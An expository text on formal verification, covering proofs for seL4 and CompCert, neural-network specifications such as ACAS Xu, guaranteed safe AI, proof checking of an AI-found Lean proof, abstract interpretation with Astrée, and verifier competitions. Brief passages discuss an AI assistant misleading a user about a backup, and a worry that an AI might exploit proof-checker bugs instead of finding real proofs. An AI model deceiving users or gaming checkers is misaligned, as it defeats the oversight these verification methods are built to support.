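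The developers know the last assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing. The proof therefore doesn't rule out an attacker learning a secret from how long an operation takes. The theorem is still valid, but it covers only leaks the model can represent. The same limit applies to the confidentiality proof for 64-bit ARM processors that Proofcraft (2026), a verification company, completed in August.

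CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program allows. The proof covers infinitely many possible source programs. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, researchers compiled large numbers of random programs and found errors in the middle stages of every compiler they tested except CompCert. The errors they found in CompCert were in parts that the proof didn't cover.

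The seL4 and CompCert developers designed their code with a proof in mind, and the seL4 team changed both code and specifications when a proof became too difficult. Training does not adjust a learned system to make proofs easier, so a developer who wants a similar guarantee for such a system has to simplify something else.

### Properties that fit in a formula

The simplest option is to prove a narrow property. A standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The original version looked up its advice in a very large table, which researchers trained 45 small neural networks, each with 300 ReLUs, to replace. Each network takes five numbers about the drone and another aircraft as input and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

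Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten specifications for these networks in 2017. One of them covers another aircraft that is straight ahead and approaching:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the other aircraft | −0.06 to 0.06 radians from straight ahead |
| Its heading relative to the drone's | at least 3.10 radians, or almost opposite |
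| Drone's speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| Other aircraft's speed | at least 960 feet per second |

For every input in these ranges, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The specification consists only of inequalities on the network's inputs and outputs, so a verifier can treat it as a reachability question and search for an input that violates it.

The specification is also very narrow. Two aircraft this close and this fast would pass each other in less than a second. Even if a network always advises a turn in this situation, the aircraft might still collide. Ruling out a collision requires a model of how the aircraft fly as well as a proof about the network.

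Local robustness is a similar property for networks that classify pictures. Take a picture x₀ and a small tolerance ε. The network is robust at x₀ if

for every picture x: if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then label(x) = label(x₀)

For a gray picture of 28 by 28 pixels and a tolerance of two brightness levels, the formula covers up to 5⁷⁸⁴ pictures, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, so a verifier has to reason about all of them together. The formula needs no definition of a dog, because it uses the network's own label for x₀ as the standard. A network therefore counts as robust even if it labels a dog as a cat and keeps doing so after every small change, or if it labels every picture "cat".

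Developers can't fix this by requiring robustness at every picture. A series of changes, each no larger than ε, can turn a dog picture into a cat picture. If none of these changes affected the label, both pictures would have the same label. So a developer must choose the pictures at which the network should be robust, but doesn't have the pictures that users will send until after release.

### Why harm and deception have no comparable formula

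The specifications for ACAS Xu and for robustness mention only a network's inputs and outputs, but harm happens outside the network. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, and point out that whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world. For example, "Take two tablets" may be good advice for one person and dangerous for someone with kidney disease who types the same question. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to find beliefs in the network's numbers. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

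Deception raises all of these difficulties together. Suppose a coding assistant reports that a backup has finished. The report may be true, an honest mistake or a lie, and the sentence is the same in each case. A specification of deception would have to refer to the state of the backup, to whatever inside the model corresponds to a belief about it, and to what the user will conclude. The user's conclusion matters because an assistant can mislead with true sentences, for example by reporting that the backup program ran without mentioning that it failed. Nobody knows how to write these conditions as inequalities between a model's inputs and outputs.

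One response is to use a proxy, such as a second network's score for how harmful a text is. A verifier could then try to prove that the score always stays low, but the proof would guarantee harmlessness only if that network were always right. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once someone optimizes for it. A score that tracks harm well in ordinary conversations may fail on the outputs of a system that has learned to keep the score low.

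Researchers have also tried to learn the specification from data about people's choices. But as Dalrymple and colleagues note, even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data don't determine what people want, because several different sets of preferences fit the data equally well.

A specification for the whole system is sometimes easier to write than one for its learned part. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but an engineer can use the positions of people and cars to require that a car never touch a pedestrian. Some useful requirements also avoid general concepts like harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. An engineer can also require that a program never delete a file outside the project folder, without defining which deletions would hurt the user. These requirements don't cover many kinds of harm, but a machine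 can check them.

### Systems built to be easy to check

A developer can also restrict the system. Melo and colleagues propose starting with a finite set of parts that provably have some property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, so nobody needs to verify each one separately. Their main example is halting. A single network layer always halts, and so does one layer followed by another, which means a network with any finite number of layers halts. If the network's input has L bits, a checker can in principle try all 2^L inputs and apply a judge to each output.

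An agent's loop may still run forever, so Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. The agent would then stay in that state or within a small group of such states. They suggest about 32 final states, few enough for specialists to examine each one carefully.

The restriction rules out tasks that need more steps than the limit. A system that always halts can still do harm and, as Melo and colleagues say, halting only makes alignment decidable. They also want the check to be practical, but their example of a tractable limit is 2⁸⁰ steps, which would take about 38 million years at a billion steps per second.

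Unlike halting, many properties can be lost when programs are combined. Suppose one tool lists files that nobody has opened for a year, and another deletes exactly the files on a list. Each meets its own specification, but together they may delete a file outside the project folder.

Melo and colleagues also describe a filter that works with any model that halts. A judge program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a fixed output that it is known to accept, such as a refusal. The combined system then always produces outputs the judge accepts, but it must run the judge every time and loses anything useful in the rejected outputs. The developer also has to write the judge, and nobody knows how to do that for requirements like "causes no harm."

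The signs of a network's weights are enough to prove some properties. One is monotonicity, for example that a credit-risk score never falls when a risk factor rises. Checking this is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks in general, but if none of the weights is negative, a checker only has to look at each weight once. Raising an input to such a network can't lower any of the sums in the first layer, and ReLU never turns an increase into a decrease. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the output can't fall.

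This check rejects many networks that are monotone. One is Bollig's small network that returns the larger of two numbers. Raising either input never lowers the result, but the network computes x₁ − x₂ as an intermediate step, which uses a negative weight. A ReLU network without negative weights also can't represent a risk that rises and then levels off, because its slope never decreases as an input grows. Designers can represent such shapes by taking the minimum and maximum of groups of sums, which also preserves monotonicity. A monotone score can still be inaccurate or unfair.

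Another approach is to train a network and then deploy a simpler system that imitates it. One such system is a decision tree, which selects an action through a series of tests, such as whether a ball is more than 3 cm to the left. In 2018, Osbert Bastani and colleagues extracted trees from trained networks by recording a network's actions in many situations and fitting a tree to them. They then ran the tree, recorded what the network would have done in the situations the tree reached, and fitted a new tree to all the data. The repetition is important because a tree's mistakes lead to situations that the network would not have reached.

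Each route through a tree is a short list of inequalities, so a verifier can check every route. One of the extracted trees provably never loses a toy version of the video game *Pong*. The proof also uses the exact rules for how the ball moves, which are known because the game is a program. The proof covers only the tree, so the developer has to deploy the tree instead of the network. The method suits tasks with a few meaningful inputs, such as the position and speed of a ball. A tree imitating a language model would need tests for tokens in every possible context, and would probably be as hard to check as the model.

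### Checking the output and not its producer

A developer who can't simplify a system may still be able to check what it produces. In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code for running programs from untrusted sources. The recipient publishes a safety policy, and the producer sends each program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. A small checker on the recipient's computer verifies the proof. This protects the recipient even if the producer is careless or hostile, because the checker rejects false proofs. If someone alters the program in transit, either the proof no longer matches it or the altered program still obeys the policy.

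The producer must find the proof, which is harder than checking it. In Pérez-Acle's terms, the gatekeeper admits a confirmable set, which excludes the infinitely many safe programs that have no proof in the chosen system.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how far this separation can go. Levent Alpöge found it with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean code. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, the two groups certified it after four checks:

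1. The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people confirmed this.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step of the proof is valid. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accepted it, and so did several independent checkers.

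The formal statement predates the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described their work on it the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled and that one independent checker went through the full proof in under 28 minutes.

These checks don't depend on how Claude works or what it was trying to do. The checkers would have examined the same steps in the same way if Claude had made mistakes or tried to deceive Alpöge. The result guarantees that the theorem is true, but it can't be used to predict what Claude will do next.

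People still have to check that the formal statement has the intended meaning. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog post, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The formal version requires aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c whenever n is at least 3. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

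An expert would notice this at once, but some statements are much longer. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. A simpler problem is that the code may not state the main theorem at all. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 results in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code didn't state the main theorem of the accompanying paper, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

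The checkers can also contain errors. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers spiked in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug because that was easier than finding a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless asked to, but he still built con-leche, a checker formally proven never to accept a false theorem, assuming set theory is consistent. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

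Compiling AI-written proofs can also be dangerous, because Lean code can run commands when it compiles and could in theory delete the user's files. The Xena author therefore used a sandbox when first trying to compile one of Anthropic's proofs, and the final checks on the Riemann proof used an exported version that couldn't run anything.

AI has made this kind of checking much more practical for software. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to verify the reference code for the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, more than thirty times as many as the seL4 team had written by hand. People still have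 to trust about 26,000 lines that specify the required behavior and describe how the processor executes instructions, and no proof can show that those lines match what people intended.

This approach works for outputs that have a formal requirement and evidence that a machine can check in reasonable time. Examples include mathematical proofs, programs that come with a specification and a proof, solutions to equations, and timetables that have to satisfy a list of constraints. It is harder to check that no better timetable exists, because that requires a proof covering all the alternatives. Essays, medical diagnoses and business advice have no such test, although a checker can verify details such as calculations.

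Even a successful check covers only what the specification requires. A program proven to sort a list correctly might also send the list to a stranger, unless the specification forbids it. Many of an agent's important outputs are actions, and whether an action is acceptable usually depends on what happens afterwards.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend formal guarantees to actions in the physical world. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, combines a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. The AI system can remain a black box if the verifier can produce such a proof or bound for the system or its output.

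For a self-driving car, the AI might propose a path for the next few seconds. The world model would give the possible movements of other cars and people during that time, and the specification would forbid any contact. The verifier would try to prove that no movement in the model leads to a collision on the proposed path.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that, instead of predicting what each pedestrian will do, the model could include a set of possible behaviors that the proof must cover. This avoids the need for an accurate model of human psychology. But if the set is too small, a real pedestrian may do something the proof doesn't cover. If it includes every sudden jump into the road, the car may have no provably safe option except staying parked.

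The main objection is that the physical world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Small differences can grow quickly, and people and economies are harder to describe than processors. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies.

They first point out that a guarantee can account for uncertainty about the model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is sound, but the guarantee weakens quickly. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. Someone also has to establish the error rate, probably by comparing the model with observations that may not represent the conditions the system will meet later.

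They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This reply is less convincing because such a system needs to predict the results of only one plan, and can choose one that doesn't depend on what it can't predict, while a verifier has to cover every situation in which the specification applies. Many harmful accidents also involve systems that predict the world badly.

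Their last reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The seL4 project shows the benefit, since its reviewers can examine a short list of assumptions one by one. But this doesn't mean that anyone could write, or check, a similar list for a chatbot with millions of users.

Even perfect knowledge of physical laws wouldn't settle whether a new molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on the details of human cells. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this and say developers must infer such facts cautiously from data. A proof that relies on these inferences can be no more reliable than they are.

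By December 2026, the verifier was the most advanced of the three parts. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that even simple guarantees about software required highly specialized labor. They proposed automating that work with an AI trained only on mathematics and computer science, so that it would know little about the outside world. By the end of 2026, general-purpose models such as Claude were writing proofs of such guarantees. But the proofs were about mathematics and software, where the "world" is a set of axioms or the behavior of a processor. Nobody had published a comparable guarantee about how a general-purpose language model affects its users.

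The proposal's examples show how much work remains on specifications. The one for translating code between programming languages requires the two programs to be equivalent, which is already close to a formula. The specification for a household robot includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", and the one for a medical system includes precise diagnoses. The last two describe what people want, and a verifier can't use them until someone turns them into mathematics.

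## How abstraction makes software analysis possible

Engineers often have to check existing programs that were not designed to be proved correct. They can use abstraction, replacing the program with a simpler description that covers everything it can do, and possibly more. If the description allows no errors, the program cannot have any. Patrick and Radhia Cousot turned this idea into a general theory, abstract interpretation, in 1977.

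### Running a program on intervals

An abstract run of a program gives each variable a set of possible values, rather than the one value at a time it has in an ordinary run. Intervals are the simplest useful sets. If x lies in [2, 5] and y in [10, 20], then x + y lies in [12, 25], so one addition of intervals covers every pair of values. Where the program branches, the analyzer follows both branches and then merges the results into the smallest interval that contains both.

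Each abstract step has to be sound. Let γ(a) be the set of actual states that an abstract state a covers. For every statement S in the program, the abstract version S♯ must satisfy

S(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(S♯(a))

This means that if the program executes statement S from a state that the abstract state a covers, the new abstract state covers the resulting state. When every statement meets this condition, any sequence of statements does too.

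Loops need more care, because the analyzer can't follow every pass. Take a counter that starts at 0 and increases while it is below 100:

i = 0; while (i < 100) i = i + 1

The analyzer needs an interval that covers i at the top of the loop on every pass. It could start with [0, 0], run the body and merge the result to get [0, 1], then [0, 2], and so on up to [0, 100]. This would take 100 rounds, or a billion if the limit were a billion, and some loops have no limit. The Cousots' solution is widening, in which the analyzer pushes a bound to infinity if it has moved since the previous round.

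| Round | i at the top of the loop | After the test i < 100 | After adding 1 | Merged with the starting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [1, 1] | [0, 1] |
| After widening | [0, ∞) | [0, 99] | [1, 100] | [0, 100] |
| After narrowing | [0, 100] | [0, 99] | [1, 100] | [0, 100] |

In the first pass the upper bound rises from 0 to 1, so the analyzer widens it to infinity. The next pass ends with [0, 100], which lies inside [0, ∞), so [0, ∞) is an invariant. That range is much too loose, but [0, 100] also covers everything the loop can produce, so the analyzer can recover the bound by adopting [0, 100] instead, a step known as narrowing. The loop ends only when i is at least 100, so the analyzer has proved that i is then exactly 100. The analysis took three rounds, and would take the same number if the limit were a billion.

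Narrowing doesn't always work. Suppose the test were "i is not 100". Removing 100 from [0, ∞) does not leave an interval, so the analyzer has to keep [0, ∞). It then warns that adding 1 may overflow, because an ordinary C integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647. The warning is wrong, since the loop stops at 100. One remedy is to widen in stages through a list of thresholds. If 100 is on the list, the analyzer tries [0, 100] first. Removing 100 from that leaves [0, 99], adding 1 gives [1, 100], and the warning disappears.

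### Why false alarms are unavoidable

An analyzer built on abstract interpretation is sound, and it always stops because widening lets each bound move only a limited number of times. Cousot explains in *Abstract Interpretation* (2008) that, because of undecidability, such an analyzer must raise some false alarms, which are warnings about errors that can't happen.

The Goldbach program, which opens a safe if it finds an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, shows how this works. An interval analysis of the program finishes almost immediately. Because intervals contain no information about primes, the analysis cannot rule out that the search will succeed, so it reports that the safe may open. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, this is a false alarm. The analyzer can finish without settling the conjecture because it is allowed to give an inconclusive answer.

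Most false alarms have less exotic causes. Intervals describe each variable separately, so they lose the relations between variables. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, Souyris and Delmas, two Airbus engineers, describe a case in flight software. A function estimates values that lie between the entries of a table C. It divides by

C[G] − C[R], where G = R + 1

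In one case, each entry was more than 1 above the previous one, so the divisor could never be zero. But if R lies in [0, 3], then G lies in [1, 4], and these intervals allow both to be 2. The divisor would then be C[2] − C[2], so the analyzer warned of a possible division by zero.

An analyzer can keep some relations between variables with extra computation. The octagon domain, for example, records bounds on the sum and difference of two variables, so it can express G − R = 1. A program with 10,000 variables has about 50 million pairs, so the analyzer described in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007) tracks only small groups of variables that appear together in the code. One program had 2,600 such groups, averaging four variables each, and only 400 of them improved the result.

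The divisor in the Airbus program also depends on the table's contents, so knowing that G − R = 1 would not have been enough. The engineers added an instruction to analyze each value of R separately. For any one value, G and both table entries are single numbers, and the analyzer can calculate that the difference between the entries is not zero.

Blanchet and colleagues cite a theorem that, for any finite collection of programs, some abstraction is precise enough to avoid every false alarm. But the theorem gives no general way to find that abstraction, so someone has to work out which facts the proof needs.

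### Astrée and Airbus flight software

Researchers at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris did this work for one family of programs. Their analyzer, Astrée, checks C programs for run-time errors such as division by zero, overflow and reading beyond the end of an array. Even a modest rate of false alarms would have made it useless, because people have to check each alarm by hand. Blanchet and colleagues estimate that at a rate of 5%, this would take several years of work for a program of a few hundred thousand lines.

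Astrée's developers started with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume that nearly all alarms were false. They traced the alarms back to their causes and added an abstraction for each cause. One cause was the way the analysis handled counters. Flight control software repeats a main loop at every tick of a clock, perhaps every 10 milliseconds, and some variables can rise by one at each tick with no test to limit them. Widening raises the upper bound on these variables to infinity, which causes an overflow alarm. Astrée instead bounds them by the number of clock ticks, which it limits using the maximum flight time supplied by the user. At 10 milliseconds per tick, an ordinary C integer would take 248 days to overflow.

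Stored conditions were another cause. The code might test whether x is zero, save the result in a variable b, and divide by x much later, only if b shows that x is not zero. Intervals for x and b don't record the connection between them. Astrée uses small decision trees that keep separate information about x for each value of b. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of variables, because 36 yes-or-no variables have almost 70 billion combinations. The team found that three variables per tree were enough.

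The largest program analyzed had 132,000 lines of C and about 10,000 global variables. The initial analyzer raised 1,200 false alarms on it, and the refined one raised 11, or as few as 3 on some versions of the program. ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* reports that in November 2003 Astrée automatically proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, also 132,000 lines long, was free of run-time errors. The analysis took 80 minutes on a desktop computer.

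Souyris and Delmas wanted to find out whether Airbus engineers could get similar results without help from the tool's inventors. Their program had about 200,000 lines, and each analysis took about six hours.

| Stage | Alarms |
|---|---|
| First analysis | 467 |
| After adjusting the settings for loops | 327 |
| After the instruction to treat each value of R separately | 11 |
| After the remaining work | no false alarms |

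At least one of the last 11 alarms was real. The code added two constants and stored the result, 3,090,427,953, in an ordinary integer, which is too small to hold it. The C standard leaves the outcome to the compiler, and most compilers handle it sensibly, but the programmer probably did not intend to rely on that.

The engineers had to resolve every alarm, even those that looked harmless, because a real error can keep Astrée from reporting later ones. If a program computes 1/X twice in a row and X might be zero, Astrée warns only about the first division, because it analyzes the rest of the program as if any run with X = 0 had already stopped there.

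Souyris and Delmas note that a program without run-time errors could still be unsafe, for example if it moves a control surface the wrong way. They also note that the proof depends on the input ranges and flight length that the user supplies.

Achieving so few alarms took specialized work, and the success did not automatically carry over to other software. A successor, AstréeA, analyzes programs whose tasks can interrupt one another. After four years, AstréeA could analyze an Airbus program of 1.6 million lines, but still with many alarms, according to *INS*, from ANR, the French agency that funded the project.

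### Refining an abstraction automatically

The ENS team refined its abstractions by hand. Counterexample-guided refinement automates this step. Microsoft's SLAM project, led by Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani, made the technique well known by using it to check Windows device drivers, the programs that connect the operating system to hardware such as network cards. A faulty driver can crash the computer. Many of the rules drivers must follow concern the order of operations. For example, a driver that has taken a lock must release it before taking it again.

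Consider a simplified driver that handles packets of data:

1. Take the lock.
2. Store the current packet count in a variable called *old*.
3. If a request is waiting, release the lock and add 1 to the packet count.
4. If the count differs from *old*, go back to step 1.
5. Release the lock.

The first abstraction leaves out all the data. It keeps only the order of the steps and allows either outcome at each test. A model checker, a program that searches every state of a finite system, then finds an apparent violation in which the driver takes the lock, skips step 3, returns from step 4 to step 1, and takes the lock again.

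The tool next checks whether the real program could follow this path. The program can't, because the count hasn't changed since step 2, so step 4 would not go back. The counterexample is false, but it shows what the abstraction left out, so the tool adds one yes-or-no fact, "the count equals *old*". Step 2 makes this true, the addition in step 3 makes it false, and step 4 goes back only when it is false. The model checker searches again and finds no violation, which proves that the driver obeys the rule for any number of packets.

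If the path had been possible, the tool would have found a real bug and could have shown the programmer how to reach it. The method avoids reporting false counterexamples, but it may never finish. Each search ends because the abstraction has finitely many states, yet the number of searches has no limit. For example, if two counters, x and y, always rise together, the tool might add "x = 1" and "y = 1", then "x = 2" and "y = 2", and continue forever without finding the one fact it needs, "x = y".

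This approach suits driver rules because proving that a driver follows a rule often takes only a few facts. Blanchet and colleagues acknowledge that SLAM and similar tools handle programs about as large as theirs, but argue that the approach would not have worked for flight software. Astrée's invariant for the main loop contained more than 80,000 facts, many of them precise numerical bounds. Model checkers of the time could not check a model with tens of thousands of yes-or-no variables.

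### Checking only short runs

Bounded model checking gives up full coverage by checking only a fixed number of passes, k, through each loop. The checker copies each loop's body k times and writes a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some input causes an error within those passes. A solver then searches for a solution. Any solution describes a real error, assuming the formula represents the program correctly, so this method avoids the kind of false alarms that intervals produce.

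Suppose the counter program deletes a file outside the project folder when i reaches 100. The checker misses the deletion with k = 50 and finds it with k = 100. Cousot classes the method as unsound because it leaves out parts of some runs. If the checker can also show that no run makes more than k passes, as it can for this loop when k is 100, its result is a proof that covers every run. No k is large enough for a program that runs until someone switches it off.

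Larger values of k produce larger formulas, and solving such formulas is NP-complete even in the simplest case. Solvers still handle many formulas from real programs. Developers who mainly want to find bugs may prefer one real error, with steps to reproduce it, to a long list of possible errors.

### What current tools can prove

The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) compares automatic tools every year on programs for which the organizers already have an expected answer. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, describe the 2026 competition, which had 36,402 tasks in C. Each task asks whether a program has one of six properties:

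- It never calls a given function, which usually marks an error.
- It uses memory safely.
- It frees all its memory before it ends.
- Its calculations with signed integers never overflow.
- It has no data races, in which parallel parts of a program access the same memory without coordination.
- It always terminates.

About two thirds of the programs have the property in question, and the rest violate it. A tool gets 15 minutes of processor time per task, without hints from a person. It receives 2 points for a correct proof and 1 for a real violation, but loses 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof. Many tasks also require a witness, a certificate that a separate program must confirm. These are the results of the three tools with the highest overall scores:

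| Tool | Tasks solved | Share of all tasks | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 16,550 | 45.5% | 7 | 3 |
| CPAchecker | 21,632 | 59.4% | 4 | 0 |
| Symbiotic | 16,158 | 44.4% | 2 | 3 |

UAutomizer won despite solving fewer tasks than CPAchecker because the overall score gives equal weight to categories of very different sizes. All three tools were wrong on fewer than 0.03% of the tasks. When they failed, they usually gave no answer, which loses no points. Soundness is still imperfect in practice, since UAutomizer and Symbiotic each "proved" three incorrect programs correct.

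Goblint, a tool that uses abstract interpretation, earned all its points from proofs, as expected, since an alarm from such a tool doesn't establish that the program has a bug. Goblint correctly proved 10,364 programs in 24 hours of processor time, with no wrong proofs. UAutomizer proved 11,686 but needed 200 hours.

Performance varies greatly between kinds of software. In the SV-COMP (2026) results, the best tool scored 3,456 of 4,440 possible points on the main group of tasks about Linux device drivers. On an Intel security module that protects virtual machines, the best tool scored 71 of 1,014, and most tools got no points. These programs are a benchmark collection, so the scores don't predict how often a tool would succeed on a company's own code. But they show that general-purpose tools still leave a large share of ordinary verification problems unsolved, whereas Astrée could reach zero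 false alarms because specialists adapted it to one family of programs.

### Why written software suits these methods

Human-written code contains a lot of information that an analyzer can use. The programming language defines many errors, so Astrée can check for division by zero or overflow without a separate specification. Types and array lengths also provide limits. If a program reads entry i of a 50-entry table, the analyzer has to prove only that i is between 0 and 49.

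Programmers usually have a reason to believe that a loop ends and that its variables stay within range. The reason is often short, such as "i counts up to 100", and intervals or octagons can express it. Blanchet and colleagues note that users can easily find suitable thresholds for widening in a program's documentation. The flight software was also simpler than C programs can be, with no recursion, little use of pointers, and no requests for additional memory while running.

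Dividing code into modules lets one improvement help in many places. At Airbus, adding a single instruction to the table-lookup function removed most of the remaining alarms, because the program called that function often and other calculations used its results. A code generator had built most of the program by assembling human-written components according to engineers' diagrams. Engineers could trace an alarm backwards through the diagram to look for the point where a variable's range suddenly grew.

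A trained network's weights don't come with documented ranges, named functions or a programmer's reason for believing that an output stays within limits. An analyzer can still pass intervals through the network's layers, because they consist of simple arithmetic, but deciding which relations between the numbers to keep is much harder.

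## Abstraction applied to neural networks

An analyzer can easily pass intervals through a network's layers, but the resulting bounds are often too loose to prove anything. This happens even in a network with one input and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where x lies in [−1, 1]

A developer might want to prove that y never exceeds 1. This is true because the network returns the absolute value of x. For x = −0.4, for example, the two ReLUs return 0 and 0.4, which add up to 0.4. But an interval analysis gives each ReLU the range [0, 1] and adds the two ranges to get [0, 2]. In fact y can't reach 2, because ReLU(x) returns 1 only at x = 1 and ReLU(−x) returns 1 only at x = −1. The intervals don't record that both ReLUs depend on the same x, just as they didn't record the connection between two table entries in the Airbus program.

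Splitting the range at 0 solves the problem. If x lies in [−1, 0], the first ReLU is always 0 and the second is at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x lies in [0, 1], the same argument works with the ReLUs exchanged. The two pieces cover every input, which proves the claim.

Another solution keeps the range whole and bounds each ReLU with a straight line. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the line that joins its two ends, so

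ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1. This works because lines, unlike intervals, record how each ReLU depends on the input.

### Linear bound propagation

The same idea works for any ReLU. Let z be the sum that enters it, and suppose z lies in [l, u]. If l is at least 0, the ReLU returns z, and if u is at most 0, it returns 0. A ReLU is undecided only if its range includes both signs, and two lines then enclose it:

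αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

Huan Zhang and colleagues used such lines in CROWN, a method they published in 2018. To find an upper bound on a network's output, CROWN starts from the last layer, where the output is a weighted sum of ReLUs. It replaces each ReLU with its upper line if the weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative. This gives a bound in terms of the previous layer's values, and CROWN repeats the step until only the inputs remain:

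y ≤ a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ + b

This expression is easy to maximize because each input with a positive coefficient takes its highest allowed value and every other input takes its lowest. CROWN finds the ranges [l, u] for the inner ReLUs in the same way, one layer at a time. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly.

Every choice of α gives a true bound, but some bounds are too loose to be useful. Suppose the developer also wants to prove that y is never negative. Using the same α for both ReLUs gives y ≥ αx − αx = 0, which proves it. Using 1 for the first and 0 for the second gives only y ≥ x, which still allows y to be −1. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts these slopes step by step to improve the bound, much as training adjusts weights.

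Even the best lines sometimes give an upper bound that is too high. Bollig's small network for finding the larger of two numbers computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ when x₂ is not negative. If both inputs lie in [0, 1], the output is at most 1. But x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], so the upper line gives (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + x₂, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1. The table shows each method's upper bound for the two networks. The split is at x = 0 for the first network and at x₁ = x₂ for the second.

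| Method | ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | Larger of two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 2 |
| Intervals after one split | 1 | 2 |
| Lines | 1 | 1.5 |
| Lines after one split | 1 | 1 |
| True maximum | 1 | 1 |

Analyzing the second network requires both the split and the lines. If x₁ is at least x₂, the ReLU outputs x₁ − x₂, so the network outputs x₁ − x₂ + x₂. The analysis can cancel the two x₂ terms if it uses lines, but not if it uses only intervals.

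### Branch-and-bound

Most leading verifiers combine bounds with splitting in a search called branch-and-bound. The search keeps a list of cases that together cover every allowed input, and treats each case as follows:

1. Compute a bound on the output. If it proves the claim, remove the case from the list.
2. Otherwise, look for an actual input that violates the claim. If one turns up, the claim is false and the search ends.
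3. Otherwise, choose an undecided ReLU and replace the case with two new ones, one in which the ReLU's sum is at least 0 and one in which it is at most 0.

When the list is empty, the verifier has proved the claim. Some verifiers split the range of an input instead, which works well when there are only a few inputs.

Each split turns one case into two, so k undecided ReLUs can lead to 2ᵏ cases. The problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every network. In practice, good bounds remove many cases early, and one split often settles several ReLUs. In the first example, a single split at x = 0 settles both ReLUs.

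The verifier also has to use the assumption behind each case. In a case where some sum s is at least 0, adding βs to an upper bound keeps it valid for any β ≥ 0, because the added term is never negative. The β-CROWN method searches for the β that makes the bound lowest. This is usually much faster than solving a linear program for every case, and a GPU can process many cases at once.

### What verifiers can settle in practice

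The annual VNN-COMP competition measures how well these methods work. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 tasks. Each task consisted of a network, a specification and a time limit, which averaged about 140 seconds. The networks included ones that classified images and malware, controlled simulated vehicles, and predicted when aircraft parts would wear out. A tool got 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for an incorrect answer.

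| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved | Penalized answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 (58.8%) | 1,182 (35.0%) | 208 (6.2%) | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 (57.7%) | 1,161 (34.4%) | 265 (7.9%) | 0 |
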